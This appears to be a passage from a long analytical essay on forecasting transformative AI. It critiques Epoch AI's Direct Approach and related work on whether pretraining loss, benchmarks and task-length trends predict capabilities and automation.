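| 20,000 tokens | 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³² |
| 200,000 tokens | 4 × 10⁴¹ | 10³⁸ |

The relationship between computing power and k-performance, which Barnett and Besiroglu describe as linear, is linear only on a chart with logarithmic axes. With the published constants, ten times the computing power makes the text that can pass as human 42% longer, and a tenfold increase in length requires about 3 million times as many operations. With the refitted constants, that increase requires about 400,000 times as many.

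Over such a long extrapolation, small differences in the constants greatly change the estimate. Refitting the constants to the same training results reduces the estimate for 20,000 tokens about 400-fold. Rounding in the published exponents alone nearly doubles it. Epoch AI's page on its interactive version of the model lists A as 306 instead of 406, which would cut the estimate by more than half.

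The calculation also requires more than 3 million times as much text as Chinchilla used. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), an essay by Barnett, addresses concerns about data in general. It cites an estimate that low-quality internet text could sustain the existing trend until at least 2030 and possibly 2050, and suggests that developers could add images, video and text written by models. But that trend doesn't lead to anything like the 5 × 10¹⁸ tokens needed by then. Text written by models is a doubtful substitute here because the aim is to match the probabilities of human text, which a model's own output doesn't reveal. Better algorithms would have to make up most of the shortfall.

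### Two numbers from an office poll

The two inputs that matter most, the slowdown factor and the required length, came from asking members of the Epoch team and averaging their answers:

| Input | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown factor | 10 | 53 | 289 |
| Required length in tokens | 3,129 | 21,000 | 141,714 |

The worked example's values of 50 and 20,000 are thus close to the two medians. The team based the length on scientific papers, which average 8.4 pages, or about 5,600 tokens, but set the median at almost four times that. A paper's length may be a poor guide to the length of the reasoning behind it, since a one-line equation can take years of thought. Barnett and Besiroglu call any choice of length "extremely speculative".

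If the two ranges are independent, the published constants give an 80% range from about 10²⁶ to 10⁴⁴ operations, so the answer is still very uncertain. Barnett and Besiroglu criticised an earlier method, which estimated computing requirements by comparing AI with brains and evolution, because its distribution spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. The 80% range from their own method spans about 18, before allowing for doubt about the scaling law. The advantage of their method is that experiments could narrow this range.

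The two ranges also imply about a 7% chance that fewer than 10²⁵ operations would be enough for transformative AI, but the largest training run at the time was that size and had not produced it. Removing that 7% would leave no chance at 10²⁵ operations and a substantial chance just above, which is odd because a failure at 10²⁵ would also make success at 2 × 10²⁵ seem less likely.

Barnett and Besiroglu therefore assume that transformative AI could arrive at any time, at a rate that rises with the size of the largest training run. They then update on the years in which it has not arrived. Epoch AI's version counts eight years at 10¹⁷ operations, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵. This smoothly lowers the probability of amounts near 10²⁵, though the team chose the exponent that controls the smoothing rather than measuring it.

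The method gives only an upper bound, so the interactive model includes another correction. It shrinks each estimate's distance from 10²⁵, measured in orders of magnitude, to 5/7 of its original size. An estimate of 10³⁵, which is ten orders above 10²⁵, becomes about 10³². This correction is as large as the effect of refitting the scaling law, and the choice of 5/7 is also a judgment.

### From computing power to a year

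Epoch AI put the cost of the largest training run of 2023, which used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, at $61 million. At that rate, 10³⁵ operations would have cost about $250 quadrillion, roughly 2,000 times the world's annual output. The date therefore depends on how quickly spending grows and hardware and algorithms improve.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* cites Epoch AI's estimates that the computing power used in training has risen about fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the amount needed by a factor of about three each year. Together, these give a twelvefold improvement a year. At that rate, starting from 2023, developers would reach the equivalent of 3 × 10³² operations in about 2030 and 10³⁵ in 2032.

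Steady exponential growth makes the date much less uncertain than the computing requirement. With a slowdown of 10, the requirement for 20,000 tokens rises to 4 × 10³⁹ operations, and with a slowdown of 290 it falls to 10³⁰. The first requirement is more than 3 billion times the second, but the corresponding dates, 2036 and 2027, are only nine years apart.

Growth cannot stay that fast for long, though. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) assume that hardware delivers 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year. At that rate, spending must nearly triple each year for computing power to quadruple. By 2032 a single training run would cost about $770 billion, or 0.7% of the world's annual output in 2023. The interactive model caps spending on a run at a share of world output, with an 80% range from 0.0137% to 1.46% and a geometric midpoint of about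 0.14%. In simulations where spending reaches its cap before AI reaches human-level performance, the date is decades later.

That explains the shape of the interactive model's forecast. Its page gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2084. The 10% date has passed without a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which should happen nine times in ten if such forecasts are well calibrated.

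The median has moved as the inputs changed. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* recorded a default median of 2036 in 2023, and Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, reported 2033 in May 2024. The change log lists faster assumed growth in spending and algorithms, the correction for the upper bound and a bug fix, but no new evidence about human judges. Some inputs on the page are also inconsistent. The main text has spending growing by 146% to 246% a year, while the appendix uses an average of about 63%, which matches the older assumption.

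Convergence Analysis tested how much the poll results matter by changing them one at a time:

| Change to the interactive model's inputs | Median date |
|---|---|
| None | 2033 |
| Slowdown between 5 and 100 instead of 7 and 433 | 2039 |
| Slowdown between 2 and 5 | 2076 |
| Required length ten times greater | 2057 |

It also ran the same team's separate notebook, which uses somewhat different assumptions. Replacing the published scaling constants with the refitted ones moved the notebook's median from 2054 to 2044.

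Hadshar replaced Epoch AI's growth rates with forecasts from the 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts. The superforecasters' forecasts moved the median date from 2036 to 2065, and the experts' moved it to 2052. Spending growth made the biggest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI expected 34% to 91%. They also put the cost of the largest AI experiment of 2024 at $35 million, well below Epoch AI's estimate for a single run in 2023.

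With the superforecasters' own growth forecasts as inputs, the model implied a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the superforecasters had given 3.75%. They must have doubted something else in the argument, such as the link between imitation and economic change, or considered obstacles that the model leaves out.

Barnett did not fully accept the model's dates either. In his May 2023 essay, he put the likely requirement at around 10³² operations, give or take three orders of magnitude. His median date for transformative AI was 2045, mainly because he expected regulation and other delays. The essay's definition of transformative AI also differs slightly from the model's, so their dates aren't strictly comparable.

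### Is it really an upper bound?

Sempere summed up the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. If a method that needs less compute exists, the forecast date will be too late, and recent progress suggests that such methods exist. Assuming the twelvefold annual improvement held until 2026, the largest training run would have been equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁸ operations. By the published constants, that is enough to pass as human for only 2,000 tokens, yet in 2026 AI solved famous mathematical problems with proofs far longer than that.

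Developers now train models by rewarding success at tasks as well as by imitation, which helps explain the difference. A reward can teach a model to prove theorems without making its writing any more human. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their loss-based analysis applies to models trained this way, because such models can go beyond imitating people.

The figure also may not be an upper bound, because a judge who reads a paper cannot always tell whether anyone did the experiment. A model could invent realistic measurements and pass as a scientist without being able to do science. Barnett and Besiroglu respond by allowing an arbitrarily strong judge, with any tools and unlimited time, who could try to repeat the experiment.

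But fooling a stronger judge, who has a smaller slowdown, takes far more compute. An ideal judge has a slowdown of 1, which raises the requirement for 20,000 tokens from 10³⁵ to about 10⁴⁶ operations. The claim that imitation implies competence is most convincing for judges who miss nothing, but the estimates that require a feasible amount of compute assume judges who miss 98% of the evidence. Most of what people miss may be irrelevant to the quality of the work, such as slight differences in how often a model uses a comma. The method still needs evidence that people notice the mistakes that matter, because the slowdown factor doesn't separate trivial differences from serious errors such as a false theorem.

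### A target smaller than the error in E

The method assumes that E is the entropy of human text, but sceptics suspect that models level off somewhere above the entropy.

Even a small difference between E and the true entropy would matter. The gap required for 20,000 tokens is 0.0044 nats, while the standard error of the refitted E is 0.03. If the best possible models of this type stay 0.03 nats above the true entropy, an ideal judge would never need more than about 59 tokens to identify one. A judge 50 times slower would never need more than about 2,900, so no amount of scaling would get such a model to 20,000.

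Chinchilla's law can't be used to derive the scaling law of a model that nobody has built. A defender of the Direct Approach could argue that developers regularly invent better types of model and that a better type would have a lower floor, but the forecast would then depend on that unknown scaling law.

A related problem is that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to general internet text instead of scientific papers. In its essay, Epoch AI says that the exponents of scaling laws tend to be similar across kinds of data, even where the other constants differ, and suggests adding about two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) to the estimate. That allowance is smaller than the 400-fold difference between two fits to the same training results.

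### Language does not supply evidence evenly

To apply the formula to whole texts, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language is stationary and ergodic. Stationary means its statistics don't change over time, and ergodic means one sufficiently long sample reveals all of them. A theorem then guarantees that the average evidence per token converges to the KL divergence. They acknowledge that real language meets neither condition, because a word can depend on something arbitrarily far back in the text. Sempere wonders whether papers that report new discoveries are a particular exception, since they contain ideas that no earlier text would reveal.

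*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) had already linked KL divergence to detection under somewhat weaker conditions. It states that if a judge accepts a fixed rate of false alarms on human text, the chance of missing a model's text falls roughly as e^(−n × KL) after n tokens. This is a standard result for independent tokens. A similar one holds more generally, but it still requires the text to be ergodic.

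Uneven evidence can also make the formula inaccurate when language meets all these conditions. The derivation assumes that the judge's confidence is close to 90% on stopping, and Sempere points out that this fails if a model is nearly perfect but occasionally produces a telltale phrase. Suppose a model produces such a phrase once in 1,000 tokens and people produce it once in a million. The average evidence per token of the model's text is 0.0059 nats, so the formula predicts that an ideal judge will need about 300 tokens. But the judge has to wait for the phrase, and reads about 890 tokens on average before stopping, including the times when the judge gives up and decides that the author is human.

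In that example the model passes as human for three times as long as the formula predicts, so the formula would overestimate the computing needed to pass for a given length. But if the telltale phrase is a serious error, passing for 890 tokens is less impressive than it sounds. A programmer who makes one disastrous mistake in every thousand lines isn't competent, even if the rest of the code looks normal.

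### Reading the model's text instead of people's

Loss measures how poorly the model predicts human text. But k-performance is defined in terms of a judge who reads the model's output, and the average evidence the judge gets per token is the reverse divergence, Σ q ln(q/p), where q is the model's probability and p is the true probability. Nobody can calculate this from the loss, because it requires p for everything the model writes. Barnett and Besiroglu derive separate formulas for human and model text, but a scaling law gives only the divergence for human text.

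The two divergences can differ a good deal. In the earlier example, where a token is A three times in four, an overconfident model gives A a probability of 99%. The divergence for human text is 0.86 bits, but the reverse divergence is only 0.35 bits. For the better model, which gives A a probability of 70%, both are about 0.009 bits. The two usually converge as a model approaches the true probabilities, which is when the method requires them to be close.

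The exception is a model that sometimes writes things no person ever would. Its reverse divergence is infinite, even though its loss may be excellent. A separate mathematical result limits the damage. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) sets out the lowest error rate that any judge can achieve between two equally likely sources,

error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of texts. Pinsker's inequality then states that TV is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence for human text over the whole passage. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a corresponding limit for judges who read a stretch of k tokens within a longer text.

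To be right 90% of the time, a judge needs a TV of 0.8 and therefore a total KL of at least 1.28 nats. So no judge who reads a fixed amount can reach 90% accuracy in fewer than 1.28/(KL per token) tokens, however large the reverse divergence is. The Direct Approach uses 1.76 in place of 1.28. Switching to the lower figure would shorten the passable text by about a quarter, and making up for that would take about eight times as much computing power. That is small compared with the other uncertainties, so the reverse divergence is a flaw in the derivation but does not seriously threaten the estimate.

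Gundlach and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating how much human text an ideal observer must read to decide which of two models predicts it better. The evidence per token equals the difference between the models' losses, so E cancels out and the reverse divergence is not needed. For 95% confidence the observer needs 2.65 nats of evidence, or about 265 tokens if the models' losses differ by 0.01 nats per token. The method is sound for comparing models, but it gives no threshold for human-level work.

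### What is known about real judges

Barnett and Besiroglu designed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would press a key to reveal a text one word at a time, and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would earn rewards for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. Comparing their average stopping point with the ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor, and repeating the test with different models would show whether it is constant. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, and Epoch AI says on its page about the interactive model that there is no reliable data on how fast trained judges are.

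An older study came close. Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, showed people the first 16 tokens of a passage and asked whether a person or a computer had written it. They kept doubling the length and repeating the question until the reader had seen all 192 tokens. The machine-written passages came from GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Paid online workers did no better than chance even on the full passages. University students who had first gone through ten examples did better, but their accuracy depended on how GPT-2 chose its words:

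| How GPT-2 chose each token | Students | Detection program |
|---|---|---|
| From all possible tokens | 71% | 79% |
| From the likeliest tokens, together covering 96% of the probability | 77% | 81% |
| From the 40 likeliest tokens | 64% | 88% |

The study allows a rough check on the poll. By the Hoffmann formula, GPT-2 Large's size alone would put its loss 0.39 nats above E, so an ideal judge would need fewer than five tokens to be 90% sure. The students were still well below 90% after 192 tokens, which implies a slowdown factor of more than 40. That is consistent with the poll's median of 53. However, the formula comes from different models and text, and the students had seen only ten examples, so they were not trained experts.

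The table is evidence against the assumption of a constant slowdown. Restricting GPT-2 to its 40 most likely tokens made its text the easiest for the program to detect and the hardest for the students. The restriction removes most of the strange words that people notice, but people don't notice that ordinary words have become too common. The ratio between human and ideal performance must therefore depend on how the text differs from human writing. The restriction also changes the model's output without changing its loss, so the loss no longer describes the text the judge reads.

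Sempere suspected that people also misread evidence, taking signs of a human author for signs of a machine, or the reverse. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) supports this. People tend to attribute text to a human when it is more grammatical and uses shorter words, but human text is less grammatical than models' text and has slightly longer words. When online workers in Ippolito and colleagues' study gave a "definitely" verdict, they chose a human author more than 70% of the time, though half the passages were machine-written. More text wouldn't necessarily help judges like these, whereas a constant slowdown implies that every judge can identify the author given enough text.

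Studies of detection programs suggest that the amount of text needed to identify machine writing also varies with the subject. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) found that accuracy improved little after 75 to 100 tokens. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) needed longer passages for fact-based text, where its measurements of human and machine writing were closer together. If people show the same pattern, a slowdown measured on web pages would not carry over to scientific papers.

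Barnett and Besiroglu also proposed testing the method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go. A researcher would fit a scaling law to models that imitate human players, choose a required number of moves and calculate the computing power needed. The researcher would then compare the result with the computing power used by the first programs to match people. If those programs needed more than the calculated amount, the upper bound would be wrong, and if they needed far less, it would be too loose to give a useful date. The 2023 report did not include these tests, and neither Epoch AI's later pages on the method nor Convergence Analysis's review gives any results from them.

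## Does lower loss show which tasks can be automated?

The Direct Approach uses loss to estimate when a model could pass as a human expert. A more modest plan is to use loss to predict whether a model will succeed at particular tasks, even if it doesn't do them the way a person would. If forecasters knew the loss at which AI becomes good enough at each task, they could use a scaling law to estimate when a model will reach that loss.

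### Abilities that appear below a threshold

In 2022 such a method looked unpromising. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. It called these abilities "emergent" and pointed out that nobody could predict them just by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on different amounts of the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then gave them twelve tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, even when one was a small model trained for a long time and the other was a larger model that had reached that loss sooner.

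On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token. These four were MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, which are collections of exam questions, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues also scored the exam questions by the probability each model gave to the right answer. They did this because critics had suggested that such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, which gives a model no credit for nearly choosing the right answer.

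Loss predicted scores well whatever the model's size, but forecasters can't tell from the flat stretch above a loss of 2.2 where improvement will begin. RACE, a reading test in much the same format as MMLU, had no flat stretch. Du and colleagues suggest that the tests with thresholds are harder, which is plausible, but they had no measure of difficulty that would have predicted the 2.2 threshold.

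Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, found a similar link across 31 public models from many organisations. A model that predicts text well can also compress it into fewer bits. The number of bits equals the model's total surprise, so compression is another way of describing loss. They measured compression on recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. In each of three areas (knowledge, coding and mathematics), the correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was about −0.95.

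A correlation that strong means that differences in compression account for about 90% of the variation in average scores. But newer models tend to have both lower loss and higher scores, so the correlation alone does not show that loss predicts better than the release date, which a calibrated signal must do. Huang and colleagues also left out poorly trained models because those models' scores were too noisy, so their straight line can't show when an ability will first appear.

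### Why 2.2 nats is not a universal threshold

Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 can't be compared with Chinchilla's loss of 1.97, because the two teams' models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are tested on the same 4,000 characters. The first splits them into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, while the second splits them into 800 tokens and has a loss of 2.3. The second model predicted the text better despite its higher loss per token, because its total loss is 1,840 nats and the first model's is 2,000. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing total loss by characters instead of tokens. In this example, that gives 0.66 bits per character for the second model and 0.72 for the first.

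No such conversion exists for losses measured on different text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational questions called CoQA. At a given loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to do better on the test. When they measured loss on a collection of computer code instead, the C4 models seemed to do better, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

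*LLMs on the Line* (2025) examined how a model's loss on one collection of text relates to its loss on another. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially, while changing the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) had a minor effect and changing the model's architecture had very little effect. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) therefore treat equal loss as a sign of equal ability only when the training data are the same. They recommend comparing loss for choosing between two model designs, but not for predicting abilities. Forecasters looking several years ahead can't assume the training data will stay the same, because developers keep changing it, often to improve at particular tasks.

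### Tasks that disappear in the average

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which may have little to do with a given task. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on arithmetic, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 0.5. The model has become much better at arithmetic, but this lowers its overall loss by only 0.0025 nats.

Loss on the task's own answers avoids this problem but still may not predict the score. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the reason on multiple-choice tests, using five families of models. A model's loss on a question depends only on the probability it gives to the right answer, but its choice also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. Suppose a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 2%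 and one wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model has a lower loss but gets wrong a question that the smaller one got right.

The team measured how closely results on each question correlated with the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of questions. When the researchers compared the right answer with the alternatives, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the probabilities into right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlation further.

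Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with loss on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as loss improved, went up and down, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Some of this irregularity came from the details of the experiment. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which had used more answer choices. The 39% may therefore not hold for other sets of models. It is still consistent with the much tidier result of Huang and colleagues, because averaging over many tests cancels out much of the irregularity that remains when forecasting a single task.

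### A small error in loss, a large error in accuracy

To forecast a score through loss, a forecaster first predicts loss from computing power, then predicts accuracy from loss. Any error in the first prediction carries over into the second, which can magnify it.

Here is an invented example. Accuracy on some task follows an S-shaped curve,

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−40(L₀ − L))),

where L is the model's loss and L₀ is the loss at which it gets half the questions right. The 40 is the steepness of the curve per nat. A forecaster expects the next model's loss to be exactly L₀ and so predicts an accuracy of 50%. If the loss turns out 0.05 nats lower, accuracy is 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 88%. If it turns out 0.05 nats higher, accuracy is 12%. The error is only about 2.5% of a loss the size of Chinchilla's, and most people would call that an excellent prediction of loss.

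To lower the loss by the same 0.05 nats, starting from Chinchilla, a developer would need a little over four times as much computing power according to Hoffmann and colleagues' rounded constants, or between eight and nine times as much according to the refitted ones. If effective computing power grows twelvefold a year, as in the faster projections for the Direct Approach, that increase takes only seven to ten months, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about the next model and still get the date right to within a year. If it only doubled each year, the same error would shift the date by two to three years.

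Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested whether forecasters would do better to skip loss altogether. Their study covers 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They predicted accuracy Q directly from the computing power C used in training:

−ln Q = A / C^α.

The constants A and α differ from test to test. For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. As C grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%, so there is no irreducible loss to estimate.

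They fitted this formula and three others to the smaller runs, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. In the table, a forecast of 51% for a true score of 50% counts as a 2% error.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Directly from computing power, simple formula | 2.0% |
| Directly from computing power, formula with a bend | 2.7% |
| Through loss, S-curve | 6.4% |
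| Through loss, straight line | 6.7% |

Loss and accuracy were closely related in these runs, so the second step worked well when the researchers knew a model's true loss. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to having to predict the loss first. *Small-Scale Experiments* points to the familiar difficulty of estimating the irreducible loss, which is why the paper's fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged further out.

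The direct method has only passed a fairly easy test, because a 6.7-fold increase in computing power is about nine months of progress at twelvefold growth a year. The errors were larger on some harder tests, at 9.7% for GSM8K and 13.4% for a set of programming problems. The team also left out models that scored within five percentage points of guessing, so the formula doesn't predict when an ability will first appear. Computing power is also not enough without suitable data. Models trained only on C4 did no better than chance at mathematics and code. The study is good evidence against adding loss as an intermediate step, but it gives little reason to trust either method for forecasts several years ahead.

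### What training after pretraining adds

All these studies concern models that have only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text. Developers usually go on to train a model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. The pretraining loss is measured before this stage, so it doesn't reflect anything the model learns later. Measuring the loss again would not help much, because the model is no longer learning to predict ordinary text and may have become worse at it. Huang and colleagues left fine-tuned models out of their main comparison for this reason.

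Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%, so the model can already solve such problems, but unreliably. If reinforcement learning makes the successful approach its usual one, the success rate on a single attempt might rise from 5% to 80%.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning does more than make existing successes more likely. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that it mostly does not, and cites experiments in which models without this training often caught up when allowed many attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found evidence of a larger effect. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a partly pretrained model improved its GSM8K results with both one attempt and 32, so the model was also solving problems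 it had rarely or never solved before.

On either view, a forecaster should look at how often the pretrained model succeeds when given many attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that this success rate generally predicted results after reinforcement learning. *Primitives and Paths* makes the related point that a model's "coverage", the probability it gives to good answers, matters in addition to its loss. Two models can have the same loss over all text but very different coverage of, say, correct proofs.

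Pretraining loss still gives some indication of later performance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared 36 training runs and found that models with lower pretraining loss almost always began reinforcement learning with a higher reward. A fitted curve explained 70% of the variation. Each model's reward then rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. A forecaster would therefore need to know both the model's loss and how much reinforcement learning the developer plans to do.

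Test scores taken partway through training can mislead as well. Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that more passes over the same examples could raise a model's scores considerably at that stage but leave it less able to improve during reinforcement learning, so it sometimes ended up with lower scores. A forecaster who relied on scores after fine-tuning could therefore misjudge which model is more promising.

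Models can also do better without more training if they have more time to answer. They can write out intermediate steps, try several approaches and check the results, with the same parameters and therefore the same loss. If the model with a 5% success rate makes 100 independent attempts at a proof, and a computer can check each one, the chance of finding a correct proof is 99.4%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the true gain is smaller. Krajewski and colleagues found that on programming problems, extra attempts helped more for models trained with more computing power.

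Tools have a similar effect. A model with a calculator can multiply large numbers correctly even if it is poor at predicting the digits of the answer. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) proposes measuring the whole system, including its tools, by how much more information it needs to produce the right result. The paper stresses that this amount depends on what the tools and surroundings already supply. The same model would therefore get a different measurement in an office with a well-organised database than in one without, so the measurement would not describe the model alone.

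### From required accuracy to cost

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) measures loss on the decisions that make up a job and estimates when automating those decisions would save money. It covers 420 tasks in which American workers classify what they see, such as inspecting luggage or identifying animals.

To find out how accurate the AI must be, they asked 3,778 people familiar with the occupations how often workers make mistakes. The AI only has to match the workers' accuracy. If a task involves several decisions, each one must be more accurate than the task as a whole, because the allowed error is divided among them. A truck inspection might consist of 20 checks, each with the answer "working" or "not working". If the whole inspection must be right 95% of the time, each check can be wrong only 0.05/20 = 0.25% of the time.

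The next step is to convert accuracy into loss. A worker with no information who must choose between n equally likely answers faces an uncertainty of ln n nats, or 0.693 nats for a yes-or-no decision. Li and colleagues fitted a formula relating accuracy to loss in their image-recognition experiments. For a yes-or-no decision, it gives a loss of about 0.237 nats at 95% accuracy and about 0.305 nats at 90%.

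They then assume that the time people need is proportional to the uncertainty they have to remove. If H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is the AI's loss and H_req is the loss the job requires, the share of labour that the AI saves is

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req),

up to a maximum of 1. If workers are right 95% of the time and the AI 90%, then r = (0.693 − 0.305)/(0.693 − 0.237) = 0.85. The AI does 85% of the work and people do the remaining 15%.

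The assumption about time comes from psychology experiments of the 1950s, in which people's reaction times rose in proportion to the uncertainty of a choice. It is less secure in a workplace, where somebody has to check every answer if the AI's mistakes look like its correct answers. Even an AI that is 90% accurate would then save little time. The 85% is realistic only if the AI can flag the cases it is unsure about and people trust it on the rest. Li and colleagues cite an experiment with radiologists in which AI predictions did not always improve diagnoses.

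To estimate costs, they trained an image-recognition model in 80 combinations of data, model size and number of possible answers, and fitted a scaling law to the results. Each further reduction in loss costs more than the one before, but saves the same amount of labour. Suppose a firm spends $10 million on the visual part of the yes-or-no task above over the life of the system. Each reduction of 0.01 nats then saves about $219,000, so the firm should pay $100,000 for the next one, but not $300,000. Partial automation is the cheapest choice if the next reduction would cost more than it saves before the AI is as accurate as the workers; otherwise, full automation is cheapest.

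There is also a large fixed cost. Li and colleagues put the cost of engineers to build and maintain a system for five years at about $3.5 million. That would pay ten workers $70,000 a year for the same period, so a firm with fewer than ten people doing nothing but this visual work could not recover the cost even if the AI replaced them all. The results therefore depend heavily on how many firms share a system:

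| Share of pay for visual work that AI could technically do | Each firm builds its own system | One system serves the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation is cheapest | 2.4% | 95.8% |
| Partial automation is cheapest | 8.4% | 3.8% |
| No automation is cheapest | 89.2% | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, not just a stage on the way to full automation. The left-hand column supports this for the work that firms automate at all, but the right-hand column contradicts it. The right-hand column is relevant because companies already sell general AI models to customers in every industry, but it assumes that one system can do the same task everywhere without adaptation. Even under that assumption, the automated work accounts for less than 4% of all American pay, because visual classification is a small part of most jobs.

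The number of possible answers also matters. In the model, when firms in the same industry share a system, AI takes over about 24% of airport security screeners' work, nearly all of it through full automation. Most of the screeners' visual tasks involve no more than ten categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on visual tasks, but these involve about 250 categories, and in the model AI takes over only about 6% of their work, all through partial automation.

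These figures estimate which automation would be profitable at roughly 2024 prices, and they have no dates attached. Turning them into a forecast would require predicting how fast costs will fall, and the scaling law would not support a long extrapolation. Its fitted floor, the counterpart of E in the Chinchilla formula, is negative, which is impossible for a real loss. Li and colleagues present the law only as a description of the range they tested.

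### Why classification is the easier case

The method suits classification because the possible answers are known in advance and usually only one is right. Researchers can therefore calculate the initial uncertainty, count the mistakes and measure loss on the decision itself. When the right answer is clear from the image, the lowest possible loss is close to zero, so researchers don't have to estimate an unknown entropy as they do for language.

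Open-ended work has many acceptable answers, and loss penalises a model for giving low probability to the one a person happened to choose. Suppose there are 1,000 equally good ways to word a reply to a customer, and a model spreads its probability evenly over them. Every reply it writes is good, yet its loss on whichever one the employee wrote is ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats. Another model might put nearly all its probability on a single reply that is fluent, common and wrong about the refund policy. Its loss would be low whenever the employee had written that same incorrect reply.

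Mistakes in open-ended work also differ in how much they matter. A firm sorting images can often treat errors of the same kind as equally serious and decide how many it will accept. But one false statement in a legal contract can do more harm than a hundred clumsy sentences, and a wrong assumption early in a research project can make all the later work useless. The time needed to correct a report also depends on more than how uncertain its wording was, because an editor may have to read the whole report to find one error.

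Li and colleagues argue that their framework applies equally to language models. The part about costs probably does, since language models also have high development costs and diminishing returns. But applying the formula for saved labour to a report or a computer program would require measuring how much of the work remains after the AI has finished, and loss on human text does not measure that. The length of the tasks an AI can complete without help is a more direct measure.

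## Do trends in benchmarks and task length forecast better than experts?

METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It reports this as a time horizon, the time people need to do tasks that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A horizon of two hours is easier to interpret outside a laboratory than a loss of 1.97 nats, because anyone can compare it with a working day. Time horizons have also grown regularly enough for forecasters to extrapolate them. Several people have forecast them by judgment too, which gives a rare chance to compare extrapolation with judgment.

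### How METR measures a time horizon

METR describes how it measures a task's length in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the length is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's data cover 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR lacked valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

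The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β log₂(h / t).

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how sharply p falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%.

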